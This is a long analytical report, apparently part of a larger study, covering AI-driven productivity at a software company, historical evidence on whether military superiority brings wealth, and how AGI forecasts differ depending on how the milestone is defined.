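*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose head of technology told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests and set no limit on spending for AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

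Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the company reached its target in the tenth month. Not all of the increase came from AI. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same over those months, and their preferred estimate is a gain of 46 percent. Two stricter methods gave gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant, though He and colleagues argue that these methods underestimate an effect that grows with use.

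The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also grew faster than routine maintenance. But the study didn't measure what the extra code was worth to customers. In the GitHub data, agents raised pull requests by 65 percent but releases by only 20 percent, so a doubling of pull requests may mean a much smaller increase in finished products.

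Code review became the constraint because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled each reviewer's load. The company let software do more of the checking.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

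This didn't cause an obvious fall in quality. Developers reversed their changes no more often than before, and AI-written code didn't need unusually many bug fixes afterwards. These figures wouldn't capture slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to change. Review is also thin in open-source projects, where *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI help closed without any explicit review.

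Spending on the main AI tool also rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, when it came to about $19 per pull request. That is small compared with an engineer's salary, but it grew much faster than output.

### What predicts a large gain

Four features seem to separate tasks where a capable machine brings a large gain from tasks where it brings a small one. The table gives rough judgements for six of the cases.

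| Task | Share of the product's cost | Human work that follows | Checking the result | Freedom to reorganise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein shapes for drugs | Very small | Years of research and trials | Slow and expensive | Low |
| Forecasting weather for farms | Small | A planting decision | Cheap and quick | Moderate |
| Reading breast scans | Large | Follow-up tests for a few patients | Slow for missed cancers | High in the Swedish trial |
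| Driving a taxi | Large | Little on most trips | Needs millions of miles | Limited by permits |
| Writing code | Moderate | Review, release, finding users | Cheap for tests, costly for review | High for new projects |
| Racing to trade | Large | Almost none | Immediate | High |

Automating a task can save at most that task's share of the total cost. Developing a new drug costs on the order of a billion dollars, including the failures. If a project needed 100 protein structures at $100,000 each, getting them free would save $10 million, or about 1 percent. A taxi driver's pay is a large part of the fare, so a machine that only matches a good driver could eventually save far more than a perfect predictor of protein structures. This comparison leaves out AlphaFold's larger value, which lies in research that nobody would have attempted without it.

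The gain from a narrow system shrinks when people must do more work after it finishes its task, as the smaller gain in software releases than in commits shows. Trading programs avoid this problem because the trade is the final product. Their owners can profit from being a few millionths of a second faster than competitors, though that profit adds little to economic output.

Easy checking matters because without it, people have to use the time they saved to look for errors. A trading firm knows at once whether it made money. Engineers can run automatic tests on new code, but a person still has to judge whether it is sensible and easy to maintain. If better AI reviewers prove reliable, this constraint on software could loosen quickly.

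Whether time saved on a task becomes extra output depends on how freely an organisation can rearrange its work. The Swedish clinics changed who read which scans. In the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code projects started since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the second estimate is statistically uncertain. The projects' age may not fully explain the difference, because the newer ones also used more modern technology, but it is usually easier to design new work around a machine than to fit the machine into existing work.

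These features fit the cases partly because they were derived from those same cases. Half a dozen examples are too few to show how much each feature matters, and different examples might point to other features.

The best-known examples also aren't a random sample. AlphaFold and chess engines are famous for how well they perform, and machines tend to perform best at tasks with clear scores and plenty of data. If such tasks are usually small parts of a larger job, famous cases will make narrow AI look less useful than it is. Less famous systems that detect card fraud or choose which advertisements to show may earn more than any of them. In 2016 Google DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40 percent. The saving began as soon as the system was switched on and needed no new product or customer.

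Publicity can also bias the evidence the other way, because companies announce successes and quietly drop tools that fail. A fairer test would pick tasks before anyone knew the results, record the four features for each, and measure output several years later.

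## Historical evidence on whether military superiority brings wealth

Rich countries tend to have strong armed forces, but this could be because they can afford better weapons, not because military strength made them rich. To find out whether military strength produces wealth, historians and economists have to trace where the money came from. A state that is far ahead in warfare might seize another country's output, use threats or protection to get better terms from other governments, or pay for weapons research that civilian firms later use.

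### Conquest

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British writer Norman Angell argued that conquest could no longer enrich an industrial country. A conqueror can carry off grain from farmland, but much of an industrial country's wealth consists of credit and contracts, which keep their value only while people expect borrowers to pay. Confiscating property would destroy that confidence and spread losses to banks and investors in the conqueror's own country, while leaving property with its owners would gain the conqueror nothing. The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* points out that people often misremember Angell as saying war had become impossible. He said it was irrational, so the outbreak of the First World War didn't refute him.

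Angell took some of his evidence from the bond market. Belgium's 3 percent bonds sold for 96 and Germany's for 82, so investors accepted a yield of about 3.1 percent from Belgium but wanted 3.7 percent from Germany. Norway, which had almost no army, also borrowed more cheaply than Russia. Angell concluded that political and military power had little to do with prosperity. But a low yield measures confidence in repayment, not wealth, and Belgium relied for its security on stronger states, which had guaranteed its neutrality in a treaty that Germany broke in 1914.

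J. H. Jones pointed out in *The Economics of War and Conquest* (1915) that, under Angell's theory, Britain had no economic reason to defend itself, because selfish motives would compel a victorious German army to leave the country exactly as it was. He also noted that Angell meant the theory only for countries that the industrial revolution had fully transformed. Belgium was one of them, but its German occupiers took machinery and raw materials and deported workers to Germany.

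In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman studied what occupiers gained from industrial societies such as Belgium. His cases are Germany's occupations in the two world wars, the Allied occupation of Germany's Ruhr region in the 1920s, the Japanese empire, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He found that ruthless invaders could exploit such societies, and sometimes develop them, by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. An industrial economy is in some ways easier to exploit than a peasant one, because it produces a larger surplus and an occupier can collect it through the ministries, banks and railways it controls.

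The armistice of 1940 made France pay for the German occupation, and Germany demanded far more than its troops cost. The economic historians Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White later estimated that the payments exceeded half of French output in 1943. The Ruhr was harder to exploit. When French and Belgian troops arrived in 1923 to collect unpaid reparations, miners and railway workers refused to cooperate, and deliveries recovered only after the German government stopped funding the resistance. Returns could also fall over time. The Soviet Union shipped whole factories home from East Germany after 1945, but in the 1970s it sold oil to its Eastern European allies below the world price.

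These cases refute Angell's claim that an occupier can't collect revenue. They are weaker evidence that conquest makes a country richer, because the revenue also has to cover the cost of winning the war. Germany spent what it took from France on a war that left Germany in ruins.

Production has also changed since Liberman's cases. In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Stephen Brooks (1999) concludes that four changes in how firms organise production around the world have together significantly reduced the benefits of conquering the most advanced economies. A factory that depends on foreign designs, parts and machines is worth much less to a conqueror if the suppliers stop delivering.

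Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, and a conqueror takes 30 percent of the country's output under occupation. If output falls to 80, the conqueror collects 24 a year. After paying 6 to hold the country, it keeps 18, so a war that cost 60 pays for itself in a little over three years. If lost supplies cut output to 30, the conqueror collects 9 and keeps 3, and the same war takes 20 years to pay for itself.

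| Author | Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell | Bond prices and the prosperity of small states before 1914 | How well weak states did | What any particular conqueror gained |
| Liberman | Occupations between 1910 and 1989 | What occupiers extracted | Whether dispersed production has lowered the return |
| Brooks | Changes in the structure of production | How far the return should have fallen | Whether it has, since nobody has conquered a leading economy recently |

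Angell and Liberman contradict each other about industrial societies, and Liberman has the better evidence because he studied actual military occupations. Liberman and Brooks could both be right, since Brooks is writing about a later economy. Brooks's conclusion also covers only the most advanced countries. A conqueror who wants an oil field needs far less cooperation from the population than one who wants a software industry, so conquest may still be profitable where wealth comes from oil or minerals.

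### Threats and protection

A strong state can also profit without occupying another country. In the nineteenth century, Britain and the United States used warships to open China and Japan to trade on terms that limited the tariffs those countries could charge. Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown calculated that open trade raised Japan's own income by at most 8 or 9 percent of its output. The gain to the countries that sent the warships is harder to identify, because Japan was a small part of their trade and merchants might have gained access later without the threat.

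The best statistical evidence on coerced trade concerns political influence rather than battle. In *Commercial Imperialism?* (2013), Daniel Berger and colleagues studied countries where the US Central Intelligence Agency had intervened to install or support a leader during the Cold War. After the interventions, these countries imported much more from the United States, with most of the increase in goods that American firms were relatively bad at producing. Their exports to the United States didn't change. This suggests that their governments bought American goods as a favour. It doesn't show that the United States got richer overall, because extra sales aren't the same as profit and the interventions had costs.

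Military protection may also support a reserve currency, the money that other governments hold as savings. Governments that hold dollars mostly hold them as US government debt, which lets the United States borrow more cheaply. In *Mars or Mercury?*, Barry Eichengreen, Arnaud Mehl and Livia Chițu examined the reserves of 19 countries before the First World War and found that a military alliance raised the share of an ally's currency in a country's reserves by about 30 percentage points. From this they estimated that American long-term interest rates could rise by as much as 0.8 percentage points if the United States withdrew from its security role.

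On a public debt of $30 trillion, 0.8 percentage points would come to $240 billion a year once the government had refinanced all of it, which is only about a quarter of what the United States spends on its armed forces. The estimate relies on how 19 governments behaved before 1914, under a very different financial system. Nobody can say with much confidence how far the US military lead contributed to the dollar's dominance, because governments tend to ally with countries they already trade with and borrow from, and the United States has had the world's largest economy for as long as the dollar has dominated.

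Allies sometimes pay for protection directly. In the Gulf War of 1991 they promised about $54 billion towards American costs of about $61 billion, which was unusually generous. South Korea and Japan each contribute a billion dollars or more a year to the cost of American bases, a small fraction of what it would cost to defend the two countries. Allied payments therefore make military strength cheaper to maintain, but in these cases they don't make it profitable.

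### Defence research and private research

Governments that want to stay ahead in warfare pay for research, some of which has civilian uses. The effect on the economy depends partly on how firms respond. They may cut their own research because the government now pays for it or has hired the scientists they need, or they may do more because public money has built laboratories and produced ideas they can develop.

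In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research and development (R&D) in an industry or firm led, on average, to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded R&D there. ITIF (2019), a technology policy institute, gives 4.3 percent in its summary of the same work. Because the second increase is a percentage of private R&D spending, its dollar value depends on how much firms already spend. In an industry where the government funds $1 billion of research and firms fund $4 billion, an extra $100 million of public money would bring $200 to $240 million from firms. If the firms started at $500 million, they would add only $25 to $30 million.

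Moretti and colleagues compared private research with earlier government funding, using data on industries in the rich countries of the OECD and on firms in France. A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may favour industries that are about to grow anyway. The economists therefore used changes in predicted defence research, which they calculated by dividing a country's total defence research budget among industries according to their usual shares. That total depends heavily on wars and threats. When the United States raised its budget after the attacks of September 2001, for example, aerospace got more money for reasons unrelated to the prospects of civilian aircraft.

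This method is much better than a simple correlation, but it assumes that a military build-up affects private research only through research funding. A build-up usually brings orders for equipment too, and a firm expecting large orders might do more research regardless of who paid for the earlier work. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that it separates the effect of funding from the effect of orders.

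Moretti and colleagues also found that the extra private research raised productivity, which makes their study the clearest evidence that military spending can increase wealth. However, they measured the effect of research spending, not of military superiority, and a country could fund the same research and still have a mediocre army. They also found that government funding in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad, so the country that pays doesn't keep all the benefits.

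The costs are large. The National Interest's *Note to Trump* cites a Congressional Research Service report that the United States spent $78.1 billion on defence R&D in 2016, more than seven times as much as the rest of the OECD combined. That was only about an eighth of its military spending, and the rest went on things like pay, fuel and finished weapons, which have less to offer civilian firms. The fair comparison is with what the same money could have done elsewhere. If civilian research is as good as defence research at attracting private money, a government that wants growth can fund energy or medical research directly and get advances in those fields as well as the spillovers.

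### Jet engines, computers and satellite navigation

Famous military inventions make the case for spillovers look stronger than the statistics do. But civilians might have developed the same inventions later without military help, in which case the military contributed only the value of having them sooner. If a technology is worth $50 billion a year and military funding brought it forward by five years, that contribution is worth roughly $250 billion, however long people use the technology.

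Britain and Germany both developed jet engines before and during the Second World War, and Boeing's first successful jet airliner shared much of its early development with a tanker for the US Air Force. Airlines would have wanted faster aircraft anyway, but in the 1930s none of them could have paid for an engine that burned so much fuel and wore out so quickly. The war probably brought jet airliners forward by many years. But *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) doesn't count aircraft engines among the technologies that transform whole economies, because they have a limited range of uses.

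Computing has a wider range of uses, and the military's part in its development is well documented. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate the paths of shells. Military and space programmes bought nearly all the integrated circuits made in the United States in 1962, when the average price was about $50. By 1968 the price had fallen below $3 and the military share to just over a third. Early military orders let manufacturers gain experience at prices that no civilian customer would have paid. The transistor, however, came from a telephone company's laboratory, and the Army helped to develop it afterwards. Ding and Dafoe add that such inventions don't require military money, since commercial developers started both the steam engine and electric power.

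GPS is the purest example, because the US armed forces designed it, paid for it and still run it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) traces it to satellites developed during the space race. The research institute RTI International estimated in 2019 that GPS had brought American businesses and users about $1.4 trillion in benefits by 2017, some 90 percent of them since 2010. The benefits since 2010 equal a little under 1 percent of American output over those years. But anyone can use the signal free, so much of the benefit goes to countries that paid nothing. The European Union later built its own system under civilian control, though it had the American example to follow.

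A strong military is neither sufficient nor necessary for a country to become wealthy. The Soviet Union matched the United States in nuclear weapons and led it for a time in space, but it stayed much poorer and spent a far larger share of its output on defence. Japan and West Germany grew rich after 1945 with modest armed forces, but both had American protection, so their success doesn't show that a country can grow rich without any military protection.

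### From wealth to force

There is better evidence that wealth brings military superiority. Michael Beckley, whose work Ding and Dafoe cite, looked at hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively. Horowitz writes that no country can keep military superiority over the medium to long term without an economic basis for it, and gives the decline of the Ottoman Empire and Imperial China as examples.

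Ding and Dafoe explain part of this link through general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and the computer. These technologies keep improving, have many kinds of uses in many industries, and become more valuable as people redesign other things around them. A screw does not qualify because almost every industry uses it, but only to fasten things together. Electricity does qualify, but factories that only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, which is why the first industrial dynamos of the 1870s did not have their full effect on manufacturing until the 1920s.

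Armed forces adopted electricity in the same gradual way, for searchlights, gun control, telegraphs and radio. Each use helped a little, and electrified factories could also produce more weapons. Ding and Dafoe argue that the forces backed by a strong electrical industry gained most. Russia was the first to use electronic jamming in combat, in its war with Japan in 1904, but its industry was too weak to build on this. Russia's electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

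Comparing electricity with submarines helps test whether Russia's problem was simply a badly run military. Submarines arrived in the same period and disrupted naval warfare at least as much as electricity did, but they had few other uses. A poorly organised navy should have struggled with both. Yet Russia had one of the world's larger submarine fleets by 1914, which fits the explanation that a state can acquire a narrow weapon without transforming its economy. This is only one comparison between two countries, and other differences between them could account for some of the gap.

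Ding makes a similar argument about economic leadership in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. The usual theory is that a country rises by dominating the most important new industry, but Ding thinks the United States got ahead by spreading new technology widely through its economy. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries that historians credit with making the United States the leading economy. According to Ding and Dafoe, a large supply of ordinary engineers helps, because a general-purpose technology needs many people who can apply it more than a few who can extend it.

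Horowitz studies the next step, from having a technology to fighting well with it. In his theory, an innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive or if adopting it would disrupt how a military works and who has status in it. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had made their careers in battleships and at first wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for them. The United States and Japan were less committed to battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. Most of Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph by the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move an army quickly.

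Horowitz disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about whether general-purpose technologies even out military power. Horowitz thinks they may, because companies sell and copy commercial technology around the world, while a purely military technology such as stealth is hard to imitate. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying a dynamo isn't the same as electrifying an army. Both can be right, because a weaker state can quickly copy a particular application, as happened with several of the drone and hacking methods in current conflicts, and still lack the engineers and factories to adopt many others.

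### Which route fits which kind of AI

Horowitz compares narrow AI to electricity because narrow applications can serve so many purposes. He divides the military ones by whether they have a civilian counterpart. Software that recognises objects in drone footage does much the same job as software that labels holiday photographs, so it can earn money in the civilian economy, but rivals can get it there too. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed has no obvious commercial equivalent. It could give its owner a longer lead, but it would not bring in civilian revenue.

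Like the submarine, a narrow system of the second kind could therefore make its owner richer only through conquest, threats or the side benefits of the research behind it. Better battle software might lower the cost of winning a war, but it wouldn't make the defeated population work or keep foreign suppliers delivering, and the revenue from conquering an advanced economy depends on both. The side benefits are more promising, but they come from the chips, methods and trained people that the project pays for, so they would exist even if the software never won a battle.

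General-purpose AI fits the pattern in which wealth leads to military power. Ding and Dafoe consider it plausible that AI will matter as much as electricity, and they complain that scholars rarely discuss how it could affect military power through industrial productivity. Pruet and colleagues write that general-purpose advances and long-run economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough for sailors to work out their longitude. Its makers built it for commercial navigation, and it then allowed European navies to reach countries that had been safe from them.

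If that pattern holds, a government that wants both wealth and military strength should care more about how widely its firms use AI than about having the best single military system. It is much less certain how long the gains would take to arrive. Electricity took about half a century to transform manufacturing because firms had to rebuild their factories. Software is quicker to install, but armies and companies still have to retrain people and reorganise their work, and in Horowitz's cases the need to reorganise held up the established powers.

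## Forecasts and surveys under different definitions

Published median forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI range from 2028 to the next century. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and they are also predicting different events, from AI passing a few tests to AI automating every job.

### Two questions on one website

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events. In July 2026, its users' median forecast was August 2028 for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and October 2032 for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The easier question was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so a system that passed its tests would once have counted as AGI on Metaculus but now counts only as "weakly general".

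| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on questions that need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad set of exam questions |
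| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 90% of interview-level programming problems right at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |
| Who can do it | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |
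| Unity | One integrated system | One integrated system |

In a Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The model car task probably accounts for much of the four-year gap between the medians, because robots lag behind software. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the harder question because its robotics test could exclude a system that already does remote office work, and because a system could pass every test and still be unable to carry out a long project.

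Most of the easier question's tests would be simple for current models, but the Loebner contest last took place in 2019, and the rules allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more. A system could therefore have the required abilities for years before anyone shows that it meets the criteria, which may be why the median forecast keeps moving later. In August 2025 the median was April 2027, and two months later it was October 2027 (Anthony, 2020). By July 2026 it had slipped 16 months in less than a year, even though the models had improved greatly.

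### Could a bundle of narrow systems pass?

A company could pass the four tests of the easier question separately, with a chatbot, a program that works out what pronouns refer to, a mathematics program and a game-playing program. Metaculus tries to rule this out by requiring that the system not be "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one test. The system must also be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress during a game.

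A bundle with a language model at its centre would be hard to judge. The language model could read the game player's records and describe its progress, which would meet the wording of the rule but perhaps not its purpose. If people disagreed, the question's author and two AI experts he chose would decide by majority vote, so the result could depend on how those three people understand the word "unified".

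The harder question also requires a single unified system, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of it on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The long Turing test guards against a bundle of fixed skills better than that requirement does, because a judge with two hours can ask about things that no part of the bundle was built to handle. Such a bundle would almost certainly fail. A general-purpose model that called on narrow tools might pass, but much of its success would be due to the model itself.

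### The same criteria, different people

The Metaculus median differs by four years depending on the criteria, but it has shifted much more over time. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) reports that the median for the harder question was about 50 years away in 2020 but had moved to 2031 by late 2024.

Forecasts also depend on who makes them. In 2022, 33 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2048 under the Metaculus definition. In August 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by November 2027. Part of this gap comes from timing, since the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out. 80,000 Hours also thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, and such people may expect faster progress than others do.

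Heads of AI companies mostly say AGI is two to five years away. They see the next models before anyone else, but they also benefit when investors believe AGI is close.

### A more demanding definition

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, and superforecasters. In April and May 2026, it asked the panel about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. Under this definition, the system can cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour.

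*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median AGI date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Unlike the Metaculus dates, these assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. Multiplying a conditional probability by that chance gives a rough overall forecast.

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
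|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s, so saying that experts give it even odds by 2050 overstates their confidence.

The word "every" makes this definition strict, because a single occupation in which AI lags is enough to delay AGI. A footnote to the same results describes AGI as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is harder because AI must beat the best humans, but easier because it doesn't have to do so on every task. The forecast is also for when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after the system appears, as the dispute over GPT-6 Astra suggests.

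An earlier LEAP survey asked forecasters to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030, and the institute at first mistakenly reported the answers as probabilities. A forecaster who was certain that 70 percent of the panel would choose slow progress and 30 percent would choose rapid progress would answer 30 percent for rapid progress, but would give it almost no chance of being the majority choice. The blogger titotal analysed the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its wording, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

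### Every task, but not every job

The largest known effect of wording comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The group asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2116.

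An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, so slow adoption can't account for the 69 years between the answers. Thinking about whole jobs may bring more obstacles to mind, such as a surgeon's responsibility for a patient or the unusual problems a plumber runs into over a week.

The survey is still useful for showing which milestones researchers expect first and how their views change from year to year. But it is weak evidence for any particular date, because rewording the question moved the answer by several decades.

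### Milestones defined by one skill

Some forecasters avoid the word AGI and instead pick the one skill they think will matter most. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, uses the "automated coder", an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company. In 2026, its forecasters gave median dates for its arrival between about 2028 and the early 2030s.

The automated coder is narrower than the institute's AGI, since it doesn't have to do the work of an accountant or a lawyer. People care about it because they expect it to speed up AI research and so lead to systems that can do other work. That expectation is a second forecast, which depends on how much of AI research is coding and on whether computing power for experiments limits the speedup. Someone could therefore expect an automated coder in 2029 and general AI much later.

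A skill-based milestone is easier to check than AGI, but this one is partly hidden from the public. Only the company knows whether its engineers still write code, and it may keep them for reasons unrelated to the AI's ability.

### Milestones defined by effect

Transformative AI is AI whose effects are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. In an influential 2020 model, the researcher Ajeya Cotra defined it more precisely as AI that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold if people used it wherever it was profitable.

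Epoch AI combined published forecasts of transformative AI in 2023, and Negele and colleagues summarise the results.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from explicit models | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2080s |
| Forecasts from people's judgement | 25% | 57% | 88% | Mid-2040s |

Epoch set the weights behind both rows using its own judgement, and the forecasts are older than every system described in the earlier sections. The forecasts also depend heavily on an assumption that is mostly untested in the models. Cotra's model estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing to train a system as capable as a human brain, then assumes that such a system would transform the economy. If weak links or slow adoption kept growth low, the system could arrive on schedule without transforming the economy.

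### What economists expect from fast progress

The Forecasting Research Institute tested that step in a survey from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked people to forecast the US economy under each of three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030 (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026).

In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or days. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as people. The scenarios don't cover how widely people use the AI.

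On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The table shows median forecasts of annual growth in US output.

| Group | Overall forecast, 2045–49 | If progress is rapid, 2025–29 | If progress is rapid, 2045–49 | 80% range for the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
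| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

No group's median comes near the 30 percent growth that some writers on transformative AI discuss. Someone who shares the typical economist's view could therefore expect AGI by some definitions without ever expecting transformative AI as Cotra defines it. But an extra percentage point of growth compounds, and economists' forecasts imply that the US economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 with rapid progress than in their overall forecast.

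The economists most often explained their low figures by pointing out that firms took decades to reorganise around electricity and computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. According to the institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the people with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh such obstacles.

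Slow adoption is a good reason to expect only 3.3 percent growth in the late 2020s. It is a weaker reason to expect only 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, when firms would have had about 20 years to adopt machines that do most tasks as cheaply as people. Korinek and colleagues calculated growth of 15 percent a year if AI did almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Much of the difference is due to adoption, because their scenario specifies how much work AI does and the survey specifies only how much it could do.

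The sample is also small and may be unrepresentative. The survey took about eight hours, and only 3 percent of the experts the institute contacted completed it. The final sample has 52 AI experts and 69 economists, only two of whom came from the group the institute recruited as well known. Respondents saw charts of past growth while they answered, which Karger and colleagues think may have pulled their forecasts towards historical rates.

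### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by breaking down the variance (a measure of spread) in economists' forecasts of growth by 2030. Disagreement about what happens within a given scenario accounts for 16 percent of the variance, compared with 0.3 percent for disagreement about which scenario will occur. Most of the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty.

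The second figure is tiny partly because these economists don't expect growth to differ much between the scenarios. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7 to 20 percent raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. If it raised growth to 30 percent, the same move would add about 3.7 points, and disagreement about AI progress would matter much more. The result is therefore good evidence about this group of economists, but it doesn't show why they disagree with people who expect explosive growth.

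Growth is also only one measure of AI's consequences, as Kokotajlo's objection to GDP suggests. The 2026 LEAP survey used statistician Nate Silver's scale of technological importance, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of reaching level 9 or higher by 2040. They were a different group from the economists, but the two results are compatible if AI could change how people live, or who holds power, without changing measured growth much.

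### Forecasts of military effects

Forecasts that connect a specific AI skill to a specific military result seem much scarcer than forecasts of AGI or growth. Several forecasting projects cover related topics. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022), professional forecasters from Metaculus addressed AI in nuclear command systems, tension between the United States and China, and the use of nuclear weapons. These forecasts could help someone estimate the danger of a crisis, but a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, for example, would not show how much of that risk came from AI.

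*Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies on International Stability* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022) treats a technology's development and its impact as separate subjects. It also divides AI by military use into command and surveillance, weapons, cyber operations, and information warfare. This division suits narrow systems better than a question about AGI would, because a country could have excellent AI for one of these uses and poor AI for the others.

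One round of LEAP questions covered security and geopolitics. A later round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered financial losses from cybercrime and the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people. Cybercrime losses are a useful measure of the practical effects of hacking skill, but not of military advantage.

A military version of the economists' survey would describe a capability, such as finding 99 percent of submarines at sea, and ask how likely a particular result would be with and without it. Governments would know more than outside forecasters, but they have good reasons not to publish what they know.

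### Writing a forecast that can be judged

The 2026 LEAP survey asked experts to forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon, METR's measure of task length, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the progress the experts expected by the end of December had already happened.

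By contrast, the claim "AI will be superhuman at finding software flaws by 2028" doesn't specify which humans the AI has to beat, under what conditions or how often, and "by 2028" could mean the start or the end of the year. The table restates it as a forecast that outsiders could judge.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Task | Find previously unknown, high-severity flaws in 20 widely used programs |
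| Comparison group | The human team that won the latest leading international hacking contest |
| Conditions | Same source code and 14 days for both sides; at most $100,000 of computing for the AI and no human help; independent judges choose the programs after the developer has frozen the system |
| Reliability | More confirmed flaws than the team in at least 16 of the 20 programs, and at most one false report in ten |
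| Deadline and judge | December 31, 2028; the programs' maintainers confirm each flaw |
| If nobody holds the contest | The forecast is void |

The last line avoids the problem with the easier Metaculus question, where a capable system may go unrecognised because nobody runs the tests. The threshold of 16 makes a lucky pass unlikely, since an AI exactly as good as the team would win 16 or more programs less than 1 percent of the time if ties were impossible. But an AI that wins 80 percent of such comparisons in the long run would still miss the threshold in more than a third of contests, which forecasters have to allow for.

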